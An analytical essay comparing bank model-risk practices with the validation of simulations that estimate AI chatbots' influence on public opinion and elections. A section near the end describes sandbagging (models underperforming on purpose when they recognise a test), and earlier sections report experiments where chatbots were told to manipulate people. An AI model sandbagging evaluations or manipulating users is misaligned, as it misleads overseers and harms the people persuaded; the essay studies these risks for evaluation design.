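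A separate group within the bank had to approve the model. Staff from the unit pressed the group to finish quickly, because the new model would end the breach. The group noticed that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that someone had to copy data from one to the next by hand. It approved the model anyway at the end of January, on the understanding that the unit would automate the process, but the unit never did.

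The unit's reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million almost overnight, although the traders had not sold anything to reduce it. Over the first three months of the year, they roughly tripled the face value of their positions, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

In January 2013 the bank published its own investigation, in which it blamed operational errors in the new model for masking the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes one of these errors, a formula mistake that lowered the value-at-risk. To measure how much a rate had changed, the formula divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates when it should have divided by their average.

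Suppose a rate rises from 10 to 12. The correct calculation divides the change, 2, by the average, 11, which gives 18%. The spreadsheet divided by the sum, 22, which gives 9%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the mistake halved every measured change and made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

Anyone who had worked through a single row by hand could have found this. The reviewers concentrated on the theory behind the model and test results that the unit itself had supplied, and they asked for only limited backtesting. The man who built the model had never built a value-at-risk model before and had worked for one of the traders whose risk it would measure.

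A Senate subcommittee ran its own investigation. At a hearing on 15 March 2013, it took evidence from the unit's former head of market risk and the leader of the bank's task force (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1*, 2013). The subcommittee found that the unit had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Another of the bank's measures had projected that the positions could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the actual loss, but a senior risk manager in the unit dismissed that figure as "garbage".

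SR 11-7 had been in force for almost a year when the new model took effect, and JPMorgan had the kind of approval process it recommends, but that process did not produce effective challenge. The unit had a strong incentive to get the model approved, and the reviewers did not have enough influence to delay it until the spreadsheets were safe. The bank's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) concedes that the unit's judgement was poor and that scrutiny did not keep up as the positions grew more complex.

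According to the magazine CFO, the task force found that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could also have done more to test what he was told about the unit.

In April, JPMorgan told investors that the unit's average value-at-risk for the quarter had been $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and changed the figure to $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* notes concerns that the bank had not adequately disclosed the change of model. An outsider comparing the April figure with earlier ones would have concluded that the risk was stable.

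The bank considered the old model too conservative, so the new one might well have been an improvement if implemented correctly. But the timing should have aroused suspicion, because a unit that had exceeded its limit got back under it by changing the calculation, as with Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions. A simple rule could have helped, such as requiring the bank to report both models' results for the first six months and apply the limit to the higher one.

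### Taking the model away

A supervisor can make a bank replace its own model with a standard formula, which usually requires more capital. The current Basel standard applies this to individual trading desks as well as to whole banks. A desk must stop using its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year. This test is still lenient. By the Basel Committee's figures, a desk whose model covers only 95% of days would pass it 51.8% of the time. A second test, which allows up to 30 exceptions at the 97.5% level, may catch some of the models that pass the first.

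The standard also adds a test that gets useful evidence from every trading day, instead of relying on the two or three exceptions a year that an accurate model produces. Each day, the bank calculates the desk's profit or loss twice, once with the risk model's simplified pricing and once with the full pricing systems it uses for its accounts. If the two series are too weakly correlated over 250 days, the desk has to use the standard formula.

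The daily comparison can show that a model omits an important kind of risk. It probably would not have revealed JPMorgan's spreadsheet error, because that error affected the size of the price moves the model predicted, not how the model valued a given move.

Barring a bank from using its model is a severe step, and a supervisor who approved the model may be reluctant to admit the mistake. In the study by Behn and colleagues, German supervisors examined every loan model before banks could use it, but the underestimates continued throughout the five years of data.

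### Limiting what a model can save

The Basel Committee agreed on an output floor in 2017. A bank can still use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. Suppose the formulas give a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give €60 billion. With the floor, it has to use €72.5 billion. If it needs a capital ratio of 10%, its requirement rises from €6 billion to €7.25 billion.

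Once a bank reaches the floor, it gains nothing by making its models more optimistic, and the supervisor does not have to prove that the models are wrong. But the floor treats a bank with truly safe loans the same as a bank with biased estimates, so it also reduces the reward for lending to safe borrowers.

The floor also has no effect on a bank that stays above 72.5%. In the German data, loans under the banks' own models had an average risk weight of 49%, about 80% of the 61.6% average for similar loans under the standard rules. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different loans, but it suggests that the floor might have left much of the bias in place.

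The EU began applying the floor in 2025 at 50% and will raise it in steps to 72.5% in 2030, so it is too early to measure its effect on how banks build their models. The United States took a stricter approach in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which stops large banks from using their models to lower their capital requirements below those in the general rules.

The 2017 agreement also limited the models directly. Banks may no longer use their own estimates of loss given default for large companies, and they must assume that every company has at least a 0.05% chance of defaulting each year. That minimum would have made little difference in Germany, where the apparently safest group had an average estimate of 0.06% and an actual default rate of 0.53%.

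### Looking inside the models

The European Central Bank tried a more laborious remedy. Between 2016 and 2021, its teams examined internal models at 65 large banks in 200 investigations and found more than 5,800 shortcomings. The ECB ordered the banks to fix them and, in many cases, to hold more capital until they did.

The review raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total covered by the models it examined, and reduced the banks' CET1 ratios by about 0.7 percentage points on average. These are the clearest figures on the effect of any of the remedies, and they imply that the models had understated risk by a meaningful amount even though supervisors had approved them.

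Some of the increase came from temporary additions for missing data or poor documentation, so it doesn't measure deliberate bias. It also doesn't show how accurate the corrected models are, which depends on how many borrowers later default. The ECB's inspections took five years, even with detailed records of past defaults to check the models against.

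## How well do simulations of AI influence hold up to such checks?

Banks can check their models against records of past defaults, but there is no comparable record of how chatbots have changed a society's opinions. Researchers have instead compared simulated people with real ones in experiments, and tested whether a simulation's results hold when its design changes slightly. Simulated people have sometimes reproduced the direction of an effect, but they are a poor guide to its size, and a claim such as "less than half a percentage point" depends on size.

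### Experiments on real people

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on real people in nine experiments, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, considered a question about public policy, investments or health supplements. The company had already published some of the results in the model card, a document describing the model.

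Participants rated their view from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The others spent at least five turns discussing the question with a chatbot that had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. In one version, the researchers gave the chatbot this goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In the other, they told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. These are the shares of people who started on the opposite side and switched, calculated from the study's counts:

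| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards alone changed many minds, so a developer that reported only "46% switched" would greatly exaggerate the chatbot's effect. On public policy, the chatbots had an effect 14 to 18 percentage points larger than the cards did. On health, the milder chatbot did no better than the cards.

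People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the policy experiments, 34% of people who read a card agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39% to 40% of those who had talked to a chatbot. The difference in donations was small enough to be due to chance. Results in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a simulation that matched British voters could still be wrong about Indian ones.

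Telling the chatbot to manipulate people changed its language more than its success at persuading them. On public policy, the share of replies containing a manipulative technique rose from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the share of people who switched positions rose by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A simulation that estimated harm by counting manipulative sentences would probably be inaccurate.

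Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that one-to-one conversations address only part of the concern about manipulating groups or whole societies.

### Simulated listeners and simulated campaigns

A cheaper kind of test replaces the person being persuaded with a language model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports a test in which ten models tried to persuade another model playing a voter. They moved the voter's opinion in the intended direction in 82.2% to 98.8% of conversations, depending on the persuader, and succeeded in 65.3% to 94.4% of cases in a separate voting test. These tests measure persuasion in a single conversation and leave out how opinions spread.

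Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a whole propaganda campaign on an invented social network. Each run had 10,000 simulated civilians. Runs with the campaign added 1,000 AI-controlled accounts that pushed a message, about one in eleven of all accounts. The researchers paired each of these runs with one that had the same civilians but no campaign, and compared how far opinions moved on a scale from 0 to 10.

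Over 13 pairs of runs, the campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. Olejnik and colleagues say these figures do not estimate real-world persuasion. They built the system to make a campaign's steps visible and to let defenders test their assumptions.

No developer based a release decision on a simulated population in DeepMind's experiments, the Shanghai tests or IO Factory. A developer could have done so privately, but DeepMind's experiments, the published work closest to a release decision, relied on real people for their main results.

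### Does the simulation work the way people do?

IO Factory's conceptual soundness is unusually easy to examine because its designers wrote down how opinions change. When a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model acting as a judge rates the post, and the program then calculates:

> change in opinion = persuasiveness of the post × trust in its source × the civilian's responsiveness × repetition × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

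If the persuasiveness is 0.5, the trust 0.6, the update rate 0.1, the judge's confidence 0.8 and the other factors 1, the civilian's opinion moves by 0.024 points. An update rate of 0.2 would double that to 0.048. The rate is a setting chosen by the researchers, much like the assumed life of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, and nobody has measured it in real people.

The differences between the active and inactive runs were statistically significant (p < 0.001), which shows that the simulated campaign affected the simulated civilians. Another thousand runs would measure that effect more precisely, but they would not show which update rate is right.

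Many simulations let a language model decide how each person reacts, which hides the equivalent assumption inside the model. A 2025 review by Larooij and Törnberg, cited in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026), found that evaluations tended to rest on some form of believability. For example, people might read the agents' conversations and judge whether a human wrote them. A simulated voter can pass this test by writing like a 58-year-old nurse, even if she changes her mind far more readily than a real nurse would.

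Zhao and colleagues argue that a simulation may reproduce a known social pattern for the wrong reasons. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply this way, so the sticks can't explain why people make mistakes.

A simulated electorate might reproduce the last election because the result was in the language model's training data. That would not help predict the effect of a chatbot that did not exist at the time. Zhao and colleagues accept that a purely predictive model can be good enough when there are outcomes to test it against. For a new intervention, which would include a chatbot with new powers of persuasion, they think modellers also need reason to believe that the simulation's causes resemble the real ones.

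### How far do small choices move the result?

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports sensitivity analyses of two social simulations, with each version run 30 times.

The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The researchers told the simulated players to be strategic and maximise their own points. GPT-5.2 players cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the researchers wrote this description as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph.

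Layout has no counterpart in a real society, so a conclusion about human cooperation should not depend on it. The gap also varied between models, from about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek's model would have concluded that layout had little effect.

Other choices mattered less. Changing how the players saw the history of the game usually moved the cooperation rate by less than 10 points. Describing the game in moral terms made players more cooperative, even though the payoffs were the same.

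The second simulation was a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation. Ye and colleagues measured the percentage of interactions that were between agents with the same opinion. This percentage rose from 46% to 54% when the researchers made the starting network slightly more clustered by opinion, and from 54% to 57% when they showed each agent ten recommended posts instead of five. Changing how often agents were active, or how much they remembered, made no significant difference.

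A modeller could therefore report either that most contact was between people with different opinions or that most was not. This sensitivity is not necessarily a flaw, because real networks differ in how clustered they are and the modeller can limit the conclusion to networks of a certain kind. The modeller cannot do the same for sensitivity to layout, because describing people in bulleted lists does not correspond to any difference between real countries.

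The results of the Shanghai tests also depended on the task. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 was the least successful of the ten models at changing the simulated voter's opinion but the most successful in the voting test. A regulator that wanted to restrict the most persuasive model would have chosen a different one depending on the test.

Ye and colleagues want the amount of checking to depend on how a simulation is used. One that suggests a hypothesis needs a little, and one that guides policy needs the most. They do not ask every researcher to vary everything, which would be extremely expensive. A developer that uses a simulated half-point shift to justify a release would need close to the most checking. It would at least have to show that the shift stays below its one-point threshold when it rewrites the voters' descriptions and replaces the model that simulates them.

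### Are simulated people easier to persuade?

The Shanghai laboratory's earlier report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), includes a test on real people. It recruited 8,913 participants, who discussed subjects such as nuclear power and self-driving cars with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. They rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after. The two reports give these results:

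| | Real people, 2025 | Simulated voter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moved in the intended direction | 41.1% to 63.1% | 82.2% to 98.8% |
| Moved the opposite way | About 15% to 28% | Rarely |

The higher rates among simulated people may not mean that they are much easier to persuade, because the studies differ in other ways. The 2026 persuaders were newer models and may have been better at persuading. Both tests also count any movement in the intended direction, so a person who goes from 3 to 4 counts as a success even though she still disagrees. DeepMind's measure is stricter because people have to cross the midpoint. The Shanghai rates also include changes that would have happened without a chatbot, and DeepMind's results for card readers show that such changes can be substantial.

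The average shifts for real people (1.83 to 2.36 points) and for the simulated voter (2.69 to 5.21 points) are hard to compare, because the figures for real people cannot be averages over everyone. With the least persuasive model, 59% of people did not move or moved the wrong way. For the overall average to be 1.83, the other 41% would have had to move by about 4.5 points each, and individual results would then have varied much more than the reported standard deviation allows. The averages probably leave out people who did not move, or ignore the direction in which people moved.

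Liu and colleagues attribute part of the high success rate to the simulated voter. Developers train language models to satisfy the people they talk to, so the models tend to agree. This would also explain why the simulated voter so rarely moved the opposite way, whereas many real people did.

Simulated people can also change how the persuader behaves. When DeepMind's researchers told Gemini to manipulate users, it used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users and 30.3% of its replies to real people. The researchers think this was probably because the two groups behaved differently in conversation. But they could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would see the replies, so the simulated users may not account for the whole gap.

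### Matching each person with a simulated double

A fairer comparison gives real and simulated people the same task. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each subject and gave their opinions again. Six language models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality and original opinion.

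Five of the six models had no systematic bias towards one side. This is a success, but averaging hid large errors about individuals. GPT-5 Mini's answer for a typical person was wrong by 0.82 points on a five-point scale, yet its average was almost exactly right because overestimates for some people cancelled out underestimates for others.

The simulated people also changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. This can matter a great deal in a vote. Suppose 100 people all "disagree" with a ballot measure, a 2 on the five-point scale. In reality, ten of them move two points, to "agree". In the simulation, twenty move one point, to "neutral". The average opinion rises by 0.2 points in both cases, but the measure gains ten supporters in reality and none in the simulation.

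Simulated people seem too easy to persuade in the Shanghai tests, but here they could make a chatbot look less dangerous than it is. Always doubling the simulated effect would not correct for this, because the direction of the error depends on the task and on what the regulator measures.

The models did much worse when Pohl and colleagues did not tell them the participants' original opinions. None of the six could produce realistic starting opinions from demographic and personality details, so the opinions they simulated later were wrong too. Many simulated populations are built from such details, like those describing the retired nurse in the first section.

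Even a simulation that starts with real opinions has this problem after the first round of conversation, because each later round starts with opinions the model produced in the one before. Small errors can accumulate until a round's starting opinions no longer resemble real ones, which Pohl and colleagues call "simulation drift". This makes a month of simulated conversations much harder to trust than a single exchange.

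General ability did not reliably predict accuracy in this study. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, made smaller errors than GPT-5.2. Some of the stronger models released since these tests may do better, but a developer would have to test each new model on this task.

### When simulated people behaved like real ones

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) reproduced several results from experiments on people. In one of those experiments, a bystander sees someone keep $10 instead of sharing it, and can pay $2 to take $6 away from that person. Real participants later trusted bystanders who had paid to punish more than those who had not.

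The first simulated bystanders, played by GPT-4o, punished every time, unlike real people. Giving them different personalities produced some variety, but the other simulated players still trusted punishers and non-punishers about equally. When the researchers prompted the players to think about what kind of person they were dealing with, the players began sending punishers 22% more money. The same design also reproduced the finding that gossip makes groups more cooperative. To reproduce the extra effect of letting groups exclude a member, the researchers had to add an instruction to think strategically.

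This shows that language models can produce recognisably human social behaviour when modellers set them up well, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict such behaviour. Cross and colleagues added components until the simulation matched results they already knew, which is closer to fitting a model than to backtesting it. Both original studies were also published years before GPT-4o, so its training data may include descriptions of them.

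A result counted as a match if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as the human result. That standard is sensible for a theory about why people punish each other, but it would not be enough for a safety case, where the size of the effect also matters. A chatbot that shifts an election result by a tenth of a point and one that shifts it by three points can both have effects in the same direction.

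Cross and colleagues used the finished design to predict that people would punish much less often in private, though still fairly often, and that groups would contribute more if they could talk before each round. These predictions have yet to be tested. Other researchers can run the experiments on people, which would be a better test than the checks so far.

### Ten correct forecasts

Suppose a developer does make its forecasts in advance. For each event, its simulation gives a range that the developer claims will contain the true effect 99% of the time. Suppose also that the ranges actually contain it only 90% of the time, so the simulation is wrong ten times as often as the developer says. If the events are independent, the simulation would still have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of passing a check that requires it to be right ten times in a row.

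| Share of outcomes the range really covers | Chance of no miss in 10 events | Chance of no miss in 30 | Chance of no miss in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 35% | 4% | Almost zero |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 1%, a developer needs enough events that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting them all right. The smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05 is 299, so the developer would need about 300 events without a miss. With one miss, the developer would need about 470.

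A bank's trading model yields 250 results a year. A developer that released four AI models a year would need 75 years to collect 300, even if it could measure each model's effect on public opinion. Simulating more voters wouldn't speed this up, because 10,000 voters in one election still produce only one election result.

Measuring the effect is itself hard. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that nobody can observe what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way. If a developer releases a chatbot before an election, nobody can observe the same election without it.

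Experiments on people avoid this problem because they include a comparison group. A developer could have its simulation predict the result of each experiment before running the experiment. DeepMind's nine experiments would provide nine such tests, close to the ten in the example. Running 300 experiments of the same average size would require more than 330,000 participants. These experiments also would not test the assumptions about how opinions spread.

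A simulation can still be useful without a record like this. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, spent more than a year working with a university's emergency planners on a simulation of a graduation ceremony that eventually had 13,000 agents. They began with situations the planners could check against reality, and moved on to emergencies after gaining some trust. The planners used the results to improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures, and did not treat them as forecasts. Planners can inspect a gate where a simulated crowd gets stuck, but officials have nothing similar to inspect when a simulation shows a half-point shift in votes.

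### One model in every role

The parts of a simulation of AI influence can share errors more completely than bank models do. In IO Factory's main runs, a single model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote the propaganda, acted as the civilians and judged how persuasive each post was.

Suppose the same model plays the persuader, the public and the judge, and it hasn't learned that months of friendly small talk can make people trust a chatbot's political advice. The persuader would never try small talk, the simulated public wouldn't respond to it, and the judge wouldn't count it as persuasion. The simulation would show no effect, and its parts would look consistent with one another. It could also overstate AI's influence if the model is unusually responsive to its own style of argument.

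Repeating the whole simulation with different models would help more than using a different model for each role, because a simulation with mixed roles would still miss the tactic if any one model overlooked it. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of overlooking the tactic. If three models' chances are independent, the chance that all three simulations miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the developer runs the same model three times, the chance stays at 20%. The real figure for models from three companies is probably in between, because they learn from much of the same text.

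Olejnik and colleagues made preliminary runs with models from two other families, Qwen and GLM. These runs showed that the software works with other models, but they did not show that the results stay the same.

A separate judge can also be unreliable. DeepMind's researchers used a language model to find manipulative techniques in Gemini's replies. The model agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but on a set chosen to include difficult examples, it agreed with ordinary raters only 57.3% of the time. The experts' judgements were closer to the model's than to the ordinary raters', so some of the disagreement was about what counts as manipulation.

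Developers can also change how stubborn the simulated public is. Liu and colleagues trained two small models to resist persuasion, partly using records of how people had behaved, and reduced the models' average change of opinion by 62% and 49%. They wanted to protect AI agents from manipulation, so the training rewarded resistance rather than accuracy about people. But a developer could use the same method to produce a simulated electorate that hardly anyone could persuade. This is a good example of why, as Luo and colleagues argue, whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

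### Models that recognise a test

A language model might behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, whereas a Fed stress test does not make loans default less often. Liu and colleagues call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately performs below its ability in an evaluation, often to avoid further oversight or restrictions. A model that did this in a simulated election would be less persuasive there than in a real one, so the developer would underestimate its influence.

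Simulated populations may be especially easy for a chatbot to recognise. Over thousands of conversations, the simulated voters might all write fluently, never get distracted and always return to the same ballot measure. Making them more realistic would remove some of these clues, but the developer would still need evidence that the chatbot behaved normally during the simulation.

Developers cannot assume that a chatbot will treat simulated users the same way as real ones. In DeepMind's comparison of the two, Gemini used manipulative techniques about twice as often with the simulated users. Sandbagging would have produced the opposite result, and the study does not suggest that Gemini suspected a test. But whatever the cause, a simulation that gets the chatbot's behaviour wrong will misjudge its influence. A developer could measure the error by comparing the test conversations with real ones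 after release, but by then it would already have made the decision that the simulation was supposed to inform.

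## Which banking practices could carry over to AI developers?

A developer could set up a model inventory next month, but it could not produce twenty years of past forecasts to check. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, found a similar divide in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which compares bank model risk management with what a company needs to control AI agents. They concluded that the rules and roles carry over almost intact, but that capital does not carry over at all. The agents they consider make payments and edit records, so some of their conclusions need adjusting for a chatbot that changes people's opinions.

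| Practice | What made it work in banking | Does AI have this? | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios set by outsiders | Records of past recessions, and a supervisor who can impose one scenario on every bank | Records of past votes, but hardly any with today's chatbots, and nobody imposes a scenario | A regulator or independent panel publishes election scenarios for all developers |
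| A rival model run by the assessor | Detailed loan data in a common format | No, because developers hold the conversations | The assessor reruns the developer's simulation with one part replaced |
| Inventory | Banks can list their models, and examiners can ask for the list | Yes | None needed |
| Effective challenge | Skilled, independent reviewers with a supervisor behind them | Skill, mostly; independence and influence, rarely | Reviewers whom the developer cannot choose or dismiss |
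| Limits on use | A bank can cap its lending in dollars | Partly, because a developer can cap users but not what they tell their friends | A small first release, or no discussion of a vote in the weeks before it |
| Backtesting | 250 trading days a year, and decades of loan defaults | No | Forecasts of experiments on people, recorded in advance |
| Consequence fixed in advance | Losses and capital share a unit, and the law backs the formula | No, and developers choose most thresholds themselves | Agreed next steps for each range of results |

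### Outside scenarios and a second model

A developer that writes its own scenarios can pick an election that is hard to influence, such as one where most voters decided months ago. An outside panel could instead specify a close referendum in which 40% of voters use the chatbot every week and 20% are undecided. If every developer used the same scenario, a regulator could also compare their results.

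A full scenario has another advantage over a set of separate averages. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the banks' formula for credit losses to AI agents:

> expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × how far the harm reaches

They warn that these factors tend to rise together. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the people who could undo them, and gives the agent access to more accounts. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, the true expected loss was 2.1 times what they got by multiplying the factors' averages.

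The same could happen with votes. Suppose that in a quiet month, 2% of voters discuss politics with a chatbot and it changes the votes of 1% of them. In the heated month before a referendum, those figures are 10% and 5%. Multiplying the averages (6% and 3%) gives an estimate of 0.18% of voters changing their vote, but in the month before the referendum 0.5% would.

The panel would have less history to work from than the Fed. Judge notes that in 2009 US supervisors could build their scenario from hardships the economy was already suffering. An AI panel would have that advantage only after a chatbot had visibly affected a vote. Jackson and colleagues write that established risk assessment methods assume engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which suits a nuclear reactor much better than a general-purpose AI system. The panel could not count on developers to supply such a list either.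 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

For this reason, Nagaraj and Lee think reverse stress tests matter even more for AI than for banks. The panel could ask each developer to assume that its chatbot had reversed the result of a referendum and to explain how that might have happened. One developer might describe a foreign government running thousands of fake supporters, and another might describe a change that made the chatbot agree more readily with one side. The answers would give the panel ideas for its next scenarios, but not estimates of how likely either event is.

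A rival model is harder to arrange, because an AI regulator has no data comparable to the Fed's loan data. An assessor could more easily replace one part of the developer's simulation and run the simulation again. This would show how much the result depends on that part, but it would not reveal errors in the unchanged parts.

Public bodies can also build simulations themselves. QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks* reports that the Bank of England is doing so with AI agents. But the Bank already knows a great deal about financial markets. An agency that simulated voters would need comparable knowledge of elections, and it would have to persuade each campaign that it was not helping the other.

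The assessor would also have to decide how much to reveal, since a developer could train its chatbot to pass a published test. Jackson and colleagues recommend "tiered disclosure", which could mean giving some readers more detail than others. For example, a regulator might publish its method and last year's voters, but keep this year's voters private until it has decided. Until then, the developer could check the method but not the result.

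### A referendum, worked through

Suppose a developer wants to release a new chatbot eight weeks before a national referendum. It has promised to act if it expects the chatbot to shift the result by 1 percentage point or more. In its simulation, the largest shift in any scenario is 0.7 points. If the developer kept an inventory like a bank's, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
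| Model | RV-3, referendum influence |
| Purpose | Estimate the largest change in the Yes share after eight weeks of public use |
| Scenarios | Twelve, all written by the developer |
| Voters | 20,000, with census details and opinions from a poll |
| Language model behind the voters | The developer's own |
| Evidence on persuasion | An experiment on 1,200 people, with one conversation each |
| Evidence on how opinions spread | None from real people |
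| Result | 0.7 points; repeat runs gave 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Owner, builder and challenger | A. Novak; S. Iyer; D. Mensah (external) |
| Validation | Incomplete; nobody has compared a forecast with a real vote |
| Not for | Other countries, local elections, or campaigns aimed at named individuals |
| New review needed if | The chatbot or voter model changes, or more than 40% of voters use the chatbot |

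Mensah replaces the language model behind the voters with one from another company and changes nothing else. The largest shift is now 1.3 points. She writes:

> **Finding.** The result depends on which language model plays the voters. Replacing it raises the largest shift from 0.7 to 1.3 points, above the threshold. Repeat runs gave 1.2 to 1.4, so chance does not explain the gap. In both versions, conversations with the chatbot shift the vote by about 0.5 points. Voters persuading one another add 0.2 points with the original model and 0.8 with the replacement. There is no evidence on which figure is closer to real voters. RV-3 does not support the claim that the shift will stay below 1 point.

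Nothing suggests that the true shift lies between the two results, since both models may have learned the same errors about how people argue about politics. Averaging the results would therefore not justify reporting a shift of exactly 1 point.

Mensah's breakdown is more useful than an average because it shows what to study next. The two versions agree about the chatbot's own conversations, the part the developer tested on real people, so repeating that experiment with 10,000 people would not settle the disagreement. An experiment in which people use the chatbot and then discuss the referendum with their friends might settle it.

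The developer could object that the replacement model imitates voters poorly. The developer may be right, but it should have to show this by testing both models against the same human data. Saying that its own model is newer or more capable would not be enough, because Pohl and colleagues found that general ability did not reliably predict how well a model imitated people.

Mensah and the developer then agree on what the simulation is good for:

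> **Permitted use.** The developer may use RV-3 to choose scenarios for experiments on people, to compare safeguards, and to justify caution. It may not cite RV-3 as evidence that the shift will stay below 1 point. The developer will give access to no more than 0.1% of voters until the referendum is over. Mensah will review these terms when the experiment on friends is complete.

The cap does not depend on either set of simulated voters. If everyone with access switched sides and each of them won over four other people, the result would move by 0.5 points. Each would have to win over nine others to move it by a full point. The bank's cap on battery loans takes the same approach.

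Such a small release would be a big sacrifice for a developer used to having 100 million customers. The developer could instead release the chatbot widely and have it decline to discuss the referendum for eight weeks. But voters would lose a source of information, and the chatbot could still influence them through related subjects, such as immigration or taxes. The developer would also need to test that safeguard.

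### Can a simulation clear a chatbot?

Under the permitted use, an unvalidated simulation can justify raising a concern but not dismissing one. The Fed's capital formula is partly one-way too. A very poor stress test result can raise a bank's buffer far above 2.5%, but no result can lower it below that.

A numerical example shows why the rule can make sense. Suppose that one chatbot in ten would really shift a referendum by more than a point. A simulation flags 40% of these dangerous chatbots, and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 chatbots:

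| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Passed | 60 | 810 | 7% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A flag raises the chance that the chatbot is dangerous from 10% to 30%, while a pass lowers it only to 7%. A simulation that misses most dangerous chatbots can therefore still be a useful alarm. The developer's incentives are another reason to give a high result more weight than a low one. The developer wants a low result, and dozens of small choices could have helped to produce it, but a high result had to appear despite those incentives.

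The weak point of this argument is that nobody knows the error rates of an unvalidated simulation. If it also flagged 40% of the harmless chatbots, a flag would mean nothing. I think the better defence of the rule is that acting on a false alarm means running a few more experiments, while acting on false reassurance could change the result of a referendum. But this defence only works if a flag leads to a closer look, and not directly to a ban.

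Critics of a developer could abuse the rule. A rival company might try twenty voter models and publish only the most alarming result. Challengers should therefore write down what they plan to change before they run anything, and report every run. Mensah's finding is convincing partly because she made a single change.

A more serious objection is that the rule discourages developers from simulating at all. In the example, a developer that runs a simulation has a 13% chance of a flag, which would delay its product, and gains nothing from a pass. Its managers would be better off not running the simulation, which would leave everyone knowing less.

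Requiring simulations is only a partial answer, because a developer can build one that never shows any risk. Signatories of the EU's code already have to model the risk of harmful manipulation, but they choose the method. Rewarding developers for running a good simulation and sharing it, whatever the result, would probably help more. For instance, a developer that gave outsiders its simulation code might get a faster review, while one with no simulation would start with the tightest limit on users.

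Trust in a simulation could also grow over time. If it correctly forecast a long series of experiments on one-to-one persuasion, the developer could cite it as evidence on that subject, but still not on how opinions spread between friends.

The rule would still delay some harmless products. In the example, 810 harmless chatbots pass but get no credit for it. That seems acceptable as long as developers can clear them in other ways, such as a large experiment on people. If the experiment found that a chatbot changed almost nobody's mind, the chatbot would have little influence to spread.

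### No agreed unit of harm

A shift of 0.7 points is below the developer's threshold of 1 point but can still decide a close vote. It would have reversed the result of Quebec's 1995 referendum, in which voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%.

Percentage points also leave out other harms, such as voters staying home because a chatbot gave them the wrong polling day. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to weigh, say, a leaked customer record against a broken regulation, and that choosing a fixed weight anyway hides a value judgement. They would keep the harms separate and require a system to be acceptable on all of them.

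For the chatbot, the developer could set separate limits on the shift in votes, on false beliefs about how to vote, and on the gap in its effects between groups of voters. Doing well on the other limits would not make up for breaking one. Separate limits seem the best available substitute for a common unit, though somebody still has to choose each limit.

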